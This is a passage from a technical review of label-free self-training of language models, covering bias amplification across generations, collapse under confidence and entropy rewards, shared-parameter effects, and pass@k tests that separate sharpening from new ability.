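Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this framework to language models. Every learner in their theory starts with the same prior, a set of initial probabilities over possible rules. The learner sees its predecessor's examples, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, picks the most probable rule and generates new examples from it. They prove that after enough generations the chain settles on a peak of the prior, such as the rule that was most probable before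 any learner saw data. If an optional filtering step excludes rules that fail at some task, the chain settles on a peak among the remaining rules.

The amplification comes from picking the most probable rule. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish in which a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the prior without exaggerating it. Similarly, a language model that only copies its own samples doesn't change on average.

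Ren and colleagues say amplification can help or hurt. If the best rule starts only slightly ahead of a bad one, the chain makes the model reliably follow the best rule. But if two good rules start almost level, the chain drops one of them.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B with a puzzle in which certain objects switch on a light. A model saw a few combinations of objects and whether the light was on, stated a rule for each object, and wrote new examples from those rules for the next generation. They report that the experiments support the theory, and *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites the study as showing that subtle biases in the models' priors grow gradually. The models learned only from the prompt, and their weights never changed. Ren and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should behave similarly because it also makes a predecessor's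 samples more likely, but they concede that self-rewarding doesn't directly fit their assumptions.

### Tests with changing weights

Guo and colleagues extended the test to fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each time starting from the same base model and using 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model. In the LLaMA runs, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Raising probabilities to a power above one would also remove rare forms first. But a measure of how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31. Ren and colleagues' theory of steady amplification doesn't predict that reversal.

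Discarding 30% of the passages at random made no difference to this measure. Keeping the 70% that a separate, larger model scored highest held it at 0.48. The experiment didn't test having the model score its own passages, so it doesn't show whether a drifting judge would have done as well.

A model can also drift toward a bias without collapsing. *Bias Amplification* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a right-leaning political bias in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, grew over generations of self-training, even with methods that reduced model collapse.

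Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less amplification. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When they restarted from the initial model in every cycle and trained it only to imitate the outputs, the trait usually persisted or faded. Of 270 runs that used free-form documents, only 12 showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth cycle or later. Some of these cases depended on tiny changes in the data. The optimistic trait grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle.

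Amplification became reliable when Roe and colleagues used DPO and kept the weights from one cycle to the next. They always labeled the latest model's output as preferred over the initial model's, without judging quality. In theory, the reward implied by such pairs equals the log-ratio of the latest model to the initial one, and each cycle multiplies that log-ratio by 1 + 1/beta, the same factor as with an updated likelihood judge. Here, though, the cycles amplify the latest model's difference from the initial model, including any trait the researchers had planted.

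When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait mostly stopped growing. A likelier explanation than the change in the exact optimum is that each short run covers only part of the distance to its optimum, and models that keep their weights between cycles keep that progress. Restarting changes the multiplier at the exact optimum only from 1 + 1/beta to 1/beta, or from 11 to 10 when beta is 0.1, which is too little to fully explain the result.

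In the DPO runs, a measure of how many continuations were plausible under the model initially rose along with the trait, whereas likelihood sharpening would predict a fall. The measure did fall in runs where the text became incoherent. Even in the milder cases, sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. In one imitation run, the optimistic model reached nearly the maximum score for its trait with replies that were mostly strings of lucky emojis.

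## Does rewarding confidence make a model better or only surer?

The theorems so far use likelihood as the reward. The best-known experiments that train without an answer key use confidence instead, and some report large gains. In one, training on a single problem raised a model's average score on six benchmarks from 29% to 51%. But when another group continued training a different model on a confidence reward, its accuracy fell from 73% to zero while its confidence kept rising.

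### Four ways to score confidence

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, typically seven or eight, and scores them. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. With an answer key, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These experiments replace that score with a number computed from the model.

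Because of the division by the standard deviation, eight responses whose confidence differs only in the third decimal place produce updates about as large as eight that differ widely. Training therefore doesn't slow down as the responses get closer in confidence.

For RENT, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the entropy at each position is −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary, and the reward is minus the average over all the tokens in the response. For Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, with a vocabulary of V tokens, the score at each position is

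self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ ln(V × p)

and the reward is again the average over the response. Entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. Self-certainty therefore depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

RENT rewards low entropy and Intuitor rewards high self-certainty, and the two can disagree. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 at one position and 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 at another. RENT favours the first position, which has much lower entropy (0.24 bits against 1.02). Intuitor favours the second, which has higher self-certainty (2.42 nats against 2.08), even though two tokens there are equally likely to come next.

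In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared self-certainty with two entropy rewards that they credit to Agarwal and colleagues (2025). One is the token entropy that RENT uses. The other, trajectory-level entropy, is the log-probability of the whole response divided by its length, so it is the theory's likelihood score corrected for length. They prove that all three rewards push the model toward lower entropy. The proof assumes that the model has a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, but contexts share parameters in a real network, and this difference turns out to matter.

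*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents EMPO, a method that scores answers instead of tokens. EMPO samples several responses to a question and groups those with the same meaning, using pattern matching for mathematics or a small language model for open-ended answers. Each response's reward is its group's share of the sample. Suppose four of seven responses give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The rewards are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the average reward is 0.43, so only the four responses that answer 12 gain probability. Repeating this reduces the entropy of the distribution over meanings, which starts at 1.38 bits here. Because EMPO adds up different derivations of the same answer, it avoids selecting an unlikely answer just because the single likeliest response ends in it. To limit overconfidence and unreliable training signals, it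 skips questions on which the responses already agree or barely agree.

Gao, Chen and colleagues dropped the reward in *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025). They sampled responses, computed the average token entropy and adjusted the parameters directly to reduce it. A reward makes whole sampled responses more or less likely, while this loss changes the next-token distribution at every position, moving probability toward the tokens that were already most likely. The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, and their trained models did best when sampled at low temperature.

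All four methods assume that correct answers tend to be the confident ones. In RENT's tests, confidence correlated with accuracy most strongly over the last few tokens of a response, where the final answer is, and hardly at all over the early ones. Tomihari and Sato's condition also applies to any fixed score, so accuracy rises only while the score and correctness are positively correlated among the responses the model currently produces. A correlation in the base model is therefore enough for accuracy to start rising, but accuracy stops rising if the correlation disappears during training.

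### How much of the gain is formatting?

Intuitor's developers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model without instruction tuning, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They compared it with two copies of the same model trained by GRPO, one using the answer key and the other using plurality votes. Their results, in percent, include two sets of programming problems (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval) and a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU-Pro).

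| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Plurality vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |

Training on self-certainty came within a few points of training on the answer key in mathematics and did better on code, which the model hadn't trained on. But a large part of the gain looks like learning to respond properly to a chat-style prompt. Every evaluation used that format except MMLU-Pro, where the gain was 0.2 points. MMLU-Pro also depends more on knowledge, so the format may not be the whole reason. The effect is clearer in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which produced repetitive text before training and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. It scored 71.1% afterwards, but that gain isn't all new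 arithmetic ability.

The RENT paper tested the formatting explanation by training six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families on each of five question sets, once with the entropy reward and once with a reward that checked only whether the answer was in the required format. Over the thirty combinations, the entropy reward raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points and the format reward by 2.8, so formatting alone accounts for about half of the gain. The entropy reward did better in 25 of the 30, with a median lead of 1.8 points. Its largest lead came with Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for high-school students, where the model scored 27.0% with the entropy reward and 15.6% with the format reward.

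Four of the five datasets, however, were used for both training and testing. Training on test questions without their answers is a legitimate way to adapt a model to those questions, but it doesn't show whether the gain carries over to others. Only GSM8K had separate test problems. On those, the entropy reward beat the format reward by 9.9 points for Mistral 7B, but the difference for the other five models was between −0.7 and +1.0 points. Some of those five were near the maximum score, which left little room for a difference, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only about 75%.

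Rewards assigned by coin flip raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B over the five sets from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same as the format reward. Majority voting reached 55.9%, Intuitor 55.5% and RENT 57.7%, though RENT's lead over majority voting disappears without the 30 AIME problems. Rewarding confidence therefore gained about three to five points more than rewarding at random, so confidence does carry some information, at least for adapting to a known set of questions.

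EMPO's headline gains are larger. Training on 20,000 unlabelled problems took the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1% on mathematics, and training on 18,000 general questions took the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro. Neither model had been instruction-tuned, so these figures mix reasoning with learning how to present an answer. Zhang and colleagues, who built EMPO, attribute the improvement to the models more consistently choosing good reasoning paths learned in pre-training, not to new reasoning skills.

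In the one-shot experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on one problem, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. Its score on a set of simple programming tasks rose from 48.9% to 65.1%. The sample problem they print is about wind pressure on a sail, which can't have taught the model to program, so whatever improved must already have been in the model.

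Their term "unlabeled" needs a qualification, because they needed an answer key to pick the problem on which the model's answers varied most between right and wrong. The key for the printed example gives 12.8, but the correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7.

The size of the one-shot gain depended heavily on the starting model. These are peak scores, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

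| Starting model | Before | Best after one-shot training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 29.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained with an answer key | 44.1 | 39.1 |

In the *No Free Lunch* experiments, Zhang and colleagues separated wrong answers from answers that only failed the format, and found that the early gains came mainly from better instruction following, with only a little from reasoning. Instruction-tuned models, which begin with lower entropy, tended to get worse. This does not fit well with RENT's results on instruction-tuned models. Part of the difference may be that RENT mostly tested on the questions it trained on.

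### Rising confidence, falling accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the same 7,500 problems as Intuitor, with each of the three rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes below that of the starting model. Some runs broke down, with very large gradients and responses that suddenly became short. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and improved throughout.

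Gao and colleagues found that scores peaked at about step 10, then fell while the entropy loss kept falling. With identical settings, the average score could differ by a factor of two depending on the random seed, so they repeated each experiment at least 16 times.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B for 115 steps, a single pass through the mathematics problems. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also ended at zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

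One cause is that these rewards are averages over tokens. Text that repeats earlier text is easy to predict, so adding it raises the average reward without improving the reasoning. If 200 tokens of working have an average entropy of 0.5 bits and 200 tokens of repeated checking have 0.01, the whole response averages about 0.26 bits. Dividing by length stops the reward from favoring short responses but makes it favor padded ones. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the final Intuitor model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had computed 284 ÷ 2 = 142 earlier. The average self-certainty in this example was 101.6, up from 93.7 at the model's best checkpoint.

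Rewarding confidence may also remove useful uncertainty. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often come where a solution changes direction or gives a reason, and the next-token distribution tends to be spread out there. Zhang and colleagues found that these words became rarer as training reduced entropy. A model that never reaches these points in a solution is more certain at each token but has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

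Neither of these explains why accuracy should rise first. Lu and colleagues construct a tiny model that shows how one fixed preference can produce both the rise and the fall. The model's first token is one of three, and only one is correct. Training doesn't change the distributions after the first token, which are least confident after the common wrong token, more confident after the correct one and most confident after a rare wrong one. These first tokens have fixed scores of 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and training shifts probability toward those with higher scores.

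| Strength of the tilt | Hesitant wrong answer | Correct answer | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2.2 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

At first, probability moves from the hesitant answer to the correct one, because the confident wrong answer is too rare to matter. Later the confident wrong answer becomes the most likely. It began as the least likely, at 1%, so likelihood sharpening could never have put it first. This is tilting, and here it makes the model worse in a way that its starting preferences wouldn't suggest. Lu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's rescaling, which keeps each update small, doesn't prevent the decline.

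The strength in the table corresponds to 1/beta in the formula for the optimum, so a KL penalty would determine where the process stops. Intuitor's default beta of 0.005 would give a strength of 200. This correspondence is loose because GRPO rescales the scores, but it suggests that the penalty was much too weak to stop the process near the peak. EMPO uses no KL penalty. A stronger penalty would help only if the experimenters knew where the peak was, and they would need an answer key to find it.

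The EMPO paper traces this idea to older work on image classifiers. Grandvalet and Bengio found that minimising entropy on unlabelled data could improve a classifier, and Tent adapts a trained model to new data by making its predictions there more certain.

### Why more training problems can make collapse likelier

He and colleagues found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently ended with the reward rising as accuracy fell. If training only sharpened the model toward its favourite answer to each problem, the number of problems shouldn't matter. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes the effect of problem count to the parameters that problems share. The theory covers rewards for agreeing with the majority answer.

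Start with one problem that has two possible answers, plus and minus, and let p be the probability of plus. With three samples per problem, the average push that training gives toward plus is

push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.5 the push is zero. It is 0.048 at 0.6, peaks at about 0.096 at 0.79, and falls to 0.072 at 0.9, because a nearly certain model has little room to become more certain. Below 0.5 the push is negative and mirrors these values. On a problem in isolation, the model therefore moves toward whichever answer it initially favored and then stops changing.

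Suppose one parameter, such as a general bias toward a certain answer token, moves all problems toward plus at once. Training adjusts this parameter by the sum of the pushes from all the problems. If two undecided problems have plus at 60% and 40%, their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel, so the parameter does not change.

Sampling noise will disturb that balance. A small nudge toward plus might move the problems to 65% and 45%. The first then pushes at +0.068 and the second at −0.025, for a net push of +0.043 toward plus. This moves the shared parameter further toward plus, which increases the imbalance again.

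The opposite happens on problems where the model is already confident. With plus at 90% on one problem and 10% on the other, the same nudge produces pushes of +0.064 and −0.080. The net push is −0.016, so the nudge fades. The effect reverses at 79%, where the push is greatest.

The outcome depends on whether the model settles on an answer to each problem before a bias shared across problems grows too large. A problem leaves the unstable range as the model becomes confident in its answer, but the parameters specific to that problem receive only its share of the training signal, which shrinks as the number of problems grows. The shared parameter receives a signal from every problem, so its growth rate doesn't depend on how many there are. With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer and the shared bias has more time to grow. If the bias becomes large enough before the problems settle,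 it flips the answers that started on the other side, and the model reaches perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems:

critical number ≈ ln(1/noise) ÷ (coupling² × ln(largest push ÷ starting push))

Here "coupling" is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, and "noise" is the size of the initial random imbalance. Halving the coupling roughly quadruples the number of problems that training can tolerate. In simulations with a coupling of 0.1, this threshold was 189 problems when they started at 54% confidence, 536 at about 62%, and 8,740 at 75%. Above the threshold, accuracy fell from 80% to chance (50%) as the reward climbed to 0.999. When every problem started above 79%, no answer changed in any run, even with much longer training.

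A second kind of coupling works against collapse. Training on one problem can also make the model more confident in its current answers to other problems, whatever those answers are. This generalisation helps all the problems leave the unstable range sooner. If it is strong enough relative to the first kind of coupling, the formula gives no critical number, and adding problems doesn't cause collapse. But it only protects against uniform answers, and the model also becomes confident sooner in answers that started out wrong.

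Ding then tested the account on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, which had to decide whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. With one of the starting models, the ordinary version collapsed in none of six runs with 16 training problems and in all six with 512 or more. A second version ran the network on each problem twice, with the two groups of digits swapped the second time, and subtracted the second output from the first, so any bias common to all inputs cancelled out. That version never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good causal evidence for the shared direction, at least in a network this small.

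Predicting collapse in advance went less well. Ding first trained each network briefly with labels and measured its couplings before the label-free training. These measurements could rank the conditions by risk, but predictions based on them were right in 71% of cases, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. Training also changes the couplings. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within the first pass through the data.

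A bonus for keeping answers balanced across problems stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. Seven of eight runs collapsed this way without the bonus, and none of 24 did when it was strong enough. But accuracy stayed at chance, because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that split the inputs evenly and had nothing to do with the sums. This happened because other shared directions took over once the bonus had blocked the first. Monitoring whether a model's answers remain varied would have missed this failure.

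Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, and the derivation doesn't cover rewards computed from token entropy or self-certainty. Problems drifting together also can't be the only cause of decline, because Gao and colleagues' models got worse after ten steps of training on a single problem. Evidently, overconfidence on one prompt can also spread through shared parameters.

### Requiring confidence throughout a response

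Lu and colleagues tried to make the confidence signal harder to exploit. They first ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and rewarded only one band of them. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast early gains and then a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth kept more of the improvement and ended at about 60% accuracy. This fits the padding explanation, since repetition adds more certain tokens but leaves the uncertain ones unchanged.

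Their method, selective internal feedback (SIF), uses all the bands:

1. Sample eight responses to a problem and set aside any shorter than 550 tokens.
2. Sort each response's tokens from most to least certain, and average the self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens spread over that ranking.
3. Count one response as beating another only if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
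4. Give a reward of 1 to a response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
5. Skip the problem if every response gets the same reward. Otherwise, update the model with GRPO.

With eight eligible responses, a winner must beat at least six of the other seven, and these rules let at most two responses win. Often no response wins, and then the model learns nothing from that problem. A very high average in a few windows no longer helps a response win.

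They trained three models on the mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. They used the checkpoint with the best validation score for the comparison methods but the last checkpoint for SIF, which makes the test harder for SIF.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
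| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Answer key | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |
| SIF, final checkpoint | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models but lost to majority voting on Llama. On the two Qwen models it also beat training with the answer key, which is a reason for caution about how well the comparison methods were tuned. The average doesn't show that SIF lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on GSM8K from 88.1% to 83.6%. Intuitor lowered that score by about as much, while majority voting left it unchanged.

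The evidence that SIF delays decline is better. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with Intuitor, accuracy on the training batches fell from 68.6% midway to 24.6% at the end. With SIF, it fell from 75.2% to 71.1%. Simpler versions still declined. One that gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty peaked at 75.9% on the validation problems and finished at 6.1%. Another that kept Intuitor's reward but randomly discarded 40% of responses finished at 15.1%. The voting seems to matter, not just the smaller number of updates.

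SIF still lost about four points in the second half of a single pass through the data, and Lu and colleagues didn't prove that it is stable. A uniformly confident but wrong response would win every vote. Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 80 steps directly on the questions of seven benchmarks, without answers. The share of questions it got right in one attempt rose by an average of 13.2 points, and the share it got right at least once in eight attempts rose by 4.8. Most of the improvement, then, came from the model more reliably reaching answers it could already find within a few tries.

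## How can sharpening be told apart from learning something new?

To test whether training taught a model something new or only made it more reliable at what it could already do, researchers mainly compare its pass@k before and after training, at small and large k. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. After Lu and colleagues' training, their model solved many more questions in one attempt but only a few more in eight.

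### Success in one attempt and in many

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the earlier formula for missing a response in every draw gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 5% chance per attempt gives about 56% over 16 attempts. Benchmark scores average this over all the problems.

On the usual reading, sharpening raises pass@1 and leaves pass@16 flat or lower, while new ability raises both. Suppose a model solves each of 60 problems 30% of the time and never solves another 40. Sharpening might raise its success rate to 95% on 40 of the 60, where the right answer was already its most common answer, and cut it to 1% on the other 20. Training that taught the model something new might instead raise its success rate to 50% on all 60 and to 10% on 20 of the 40 it never solved.

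| | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 60% |
| After sharpening | 38% | 43% |
| After learning | 32% | 76% |

On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@16 can't move in opposite directions, because both rise with the model's chance of solving it. Their averages can do so only when the model gains on some problems and loses on others. A fall in average pass@16 therefore shows that the model has become less likely to solve some problems.

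A rise is harder to interpret, because likelihood sharpening alone can also cause one. Suppose the right response has a probability of 5%, one wrong response has 10%, and 85 other wrong responses have 1% each. The table shows these probabilities after each is raised to a power and all are rescaled to sum to 100%.

| Exponent | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 2 | 12% | 87% |
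| 4 | 6% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% |

As in the earlier examples, mild sharpening makes the right answer more likely, while strong sharpening shifts probability to the leading wrong answer. This may be why Talwar and colleagues found that success over many attempts rose at an exponent of 1.5 and fell at higher exponents.

The test also misses solutions that are too rare to appear in the sample. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) is 0.16%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 10%, pass@16 rises to 81%. This looks like a new ability, but the untrained model would probably have solved the problem at least once in 30,000 attempts. Even a model that solves a problem 17% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 16 attempts.

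Guessing also inflates pass@k, as with the true-or-false questions earlier, so a model can raise its score just by guessing at questions it used to leave unanswered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that reasoning training makes models leave fewer questions unanswered. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning-trained successor, left 81. R1 was more accurate than V3 on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but it did only modestly on the newly attempted ones.

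### The same training with two different rewards

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Mittal and colleagues changed only the reward, from the untrained model's log-probability to the correctness of the final answer, so they knew in advance that the reward would cause any difference between the runs. For each problem, both runs sampled eight responses and compared each one's reward with the average of the other seven. Neither run had a KL penalty, so the likelihood run's reward is highest for a model that always gives the untrained model's single most likely response.

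They trained three small instruction-tuned models, and the table shows scores for two of them, in percent. AIME 2024 is much harder than MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| | Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, one attempt | Sixteen attempts | Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, one attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 | 87.5 | 29.5 | 45.6 |
| Likelihood reward, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 88.9 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
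| Likelihood reward, last checkpoint | 19.6 | 26.3 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Correctness reward, last checkpoint | 66.9 | 87.9 | 40.9 | 66.7 |

Likelihood training improved two of the models at first, then severely degraded them. The third, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 38.2% to 1.9% on MATH-500 with likelihood training but rose to 51.5% with the correctness reward. Choosing the best checkpoint also requires an answer key, so even the temporary gains depended on outside information.

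For Qwen3-4B, the likelihood reward rose steadily throughout training, while accuracy on held-out problems rose and then fell sharply and responses became shorter. So the decline in accuracy was not a failure of the training algorithm. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the optimum of this reward is bad, mainly because of response length.

Each extra token can only lower a response's log-probability. A careful 500-token solution whose tokens average a probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of about −53. A 10-token reply whose tokens average 0.5 has a log-probability of about −7, which makes it nearly 10^20 times likelier than the solution. Training can therefore raise the reward a lot by teaching the model to stop early.

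To test this explanation, they removed the advantage of stopping. A model normally ends a response with a special marker, and the likelihood calculation ends there too. In the control runs, the model kept generating to a fixed length even after producing the marker, and the reward covered all of that text. Graders still read only up to the first marker.

With the output length fixed, the collapse largely disappeared. Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0% on MATH-500 instead of 19.6%, and Llama at 44.5% instead of 1.9%. Both models beat their untrained versions on a single attempt, but over sixteen attempts Qwen fell from 87.5% to 79.6% and Llama from 76.3% to 72.4%. With the correctness reward and the same fixed length, both models improved on both the one-attempt and sixteen-attempt scores. The final models therefore fit the usual reading of pass@k once the length bias is removed. A drawback of fixing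 the length is that it rewards the model for useless text after the answer.

In the ordinary runs, pass@16 is often a misleading guide to which reward was used. On MATH-500, the correctness reward barely moved Qwen's pass@16, from 87.5% to 87.9%, which would usually be read as only sharpening. On AIME 2024, the best checkpoint of the likelihood run raised pass@16 from 45.6% to 60.0%, which would count as new ability, even though that reward used only the model's own probabilities.

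Milder sharpening avoided the collapse on the harder problems. Mittal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B toward the power distribution with an exponent of 1.25, again without an answer key. At the last checkpoint, its pass@16 was 62.2% on AIME 2024, 52.2% on AIME 2025 and 28.9% on problems from HMMT, another hard mathematics contest. Training with the correctness reward gave 66.7%, 52.2% and 32.2%, while the untrained model scored 45.6%, 40.0% and 21.1%. Mild sharpening thus produced most of the correctness reward's gain in pass@16. It did less well on single attempts, scoring 35.2% on AIME 2024 against 40.9% for the correctness reward.

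Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so the 14-point rise from likelihood training amounts to about four problems. Scores rose on all three contests, which is more convincing than a rise on any one. The comparison still favours outside rewards overall, because the correctness reward gave higher final single-attempt scores on all three contests and never caused a collapse.

### How much of the gain can sampling recover?

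If training with an answer key only sharpens, then sharpening the untrained model's samples should give similar scores. Karan and Du's method does this sharpening without changing any weights. It starts from a complete response, repeatedly regenerates part of it, and either keeps or rejects each new version. When the base model itself writes the new text, a likelier version always replaces the old one. A less likely version replaces it with a probability equal to the ratio of its likelihood to the old version's, raised to the sharpening exponent minus one. With an exponent of 4, a version half as likely has a 1-in-8 chance of being kept.

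Real rewrites differ in probability by much more than a factor of two. Talwar and colleagues found differences of tens of nats in log-probability, and even 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000. With differences that large, the rule almost always accepts a likelier version and rejects a less likely one, whether the exponent is 2 or 4, so the sampler mostly searches for likely text.

A later method had a similar problem. It extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically replaces the poorly weighted ones with copies of the others. With 64 partial responses, the number carrying meaningful weight fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, all 64 responses descended from six beginnings.

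The scores can still be impressive. Talwar and colleagues tested the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning on the same 500 competition problems:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% |
| Keeping the 4 likeliest of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens | 70.0% |
| The parallel power sampler | 70.6% |

Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounts for about 24 of the 32 points. Simple selection by likelihood adds seven more, and the power sampler's weighting adds less than one. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the power sampler scored 31.9%, against 31.4% for the lower temperature.

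Mittal and colleagues had mixed results with power sampling. With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 65.8% on MATH-500, nearly matching the 66.9% from training with the correctness reward, and it beat that training on a second set of quantitative problems, 30.7% to 27.2%. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, it scored 27.6%, slightly below ordinary sampling (29.5%) and far below the trained model (40.9%).

Their own tables give a reason to distrust that last result. At an exponent of 1, the power distribution is the same as the base model's, so a correct power sampler should match ordinary sampling. Theirs scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, where ordinary sampling scored 29.5%, and 47.7% on MATH-500, where ordinary sampling scored 58.3%. Some of the shortfall on hard problems may therefore come from the sampler or its settings.

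*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) moved the sampling into training. At each step, the model writes 16 responses to a question, and a frozen copy of the starting model weights them toward the fourth power of that copy's distribution. The model then trains on the weighted responses, without an answer key.

On 200 MATH-500 problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.3% to 73.3% with ordinary sampling, and from 70.1% to 78.5% at a temperature of 0.25. Published results for the same model are 76.1% for power sampling with 64 candidates and 78.0% for GRPO with an answer key. The testing procedures differ, but on this model sharpening seems to recover nearly all of GRPO's average gain. The methods may still solve different problems, since two models with the same score can fail on different ones.

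The training also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) from 82.0% to 88.5% with ordinary sampling. At the lower temperature, it rose only from 85.0% to 86.0%, which could easily be noise on 200 problems. Whether pass@k rises can therefore depend on the sampling temperature.

### Measuring the exponent

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also measured sharpening directly. If training has raised next-token probabilities to a power a and rescaled them, a plot of the trained model's log-probabilities against the original model's is a straight line with slope a. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and a slope of 4 means the trained model behaves like the original at a temperature of 0.25. They fitted this line over the 200 most likely tokens at many points in the text and took the median slope.

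For this measurement they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the 7-billion-parameter one as the frozen model. The target exponent was 4, and the measured slope was 2.02. Adding a term that keeps each next-token distribution close to the frozen model's low-temperature distribution lowered the slope, to 1.19 at the strongest setting. Ordinary distillation, which uses only that term, gave a slope of 1.14.

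The slope was 2.02 on text that the trained model wrote, but 1.21 on text from the original model. The training signal came entirely from the model's own responses, so the sharpening is strongest in the contexts that those responses lead to. Testing the trained model only on the original model's text would have missed most of the sharpening.

The slope is an exponent for next-token distributions, so it can't show that whole responses follow a power distribution. It also measures only how steep the fitted line is, so a model that had learned a new method could still have a slope above 1, with the tokens that mattered lying far from the line. Testing likelihood sharpening would also require measuring how far tokens lie from the line.

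### Do outside rewards add ability?

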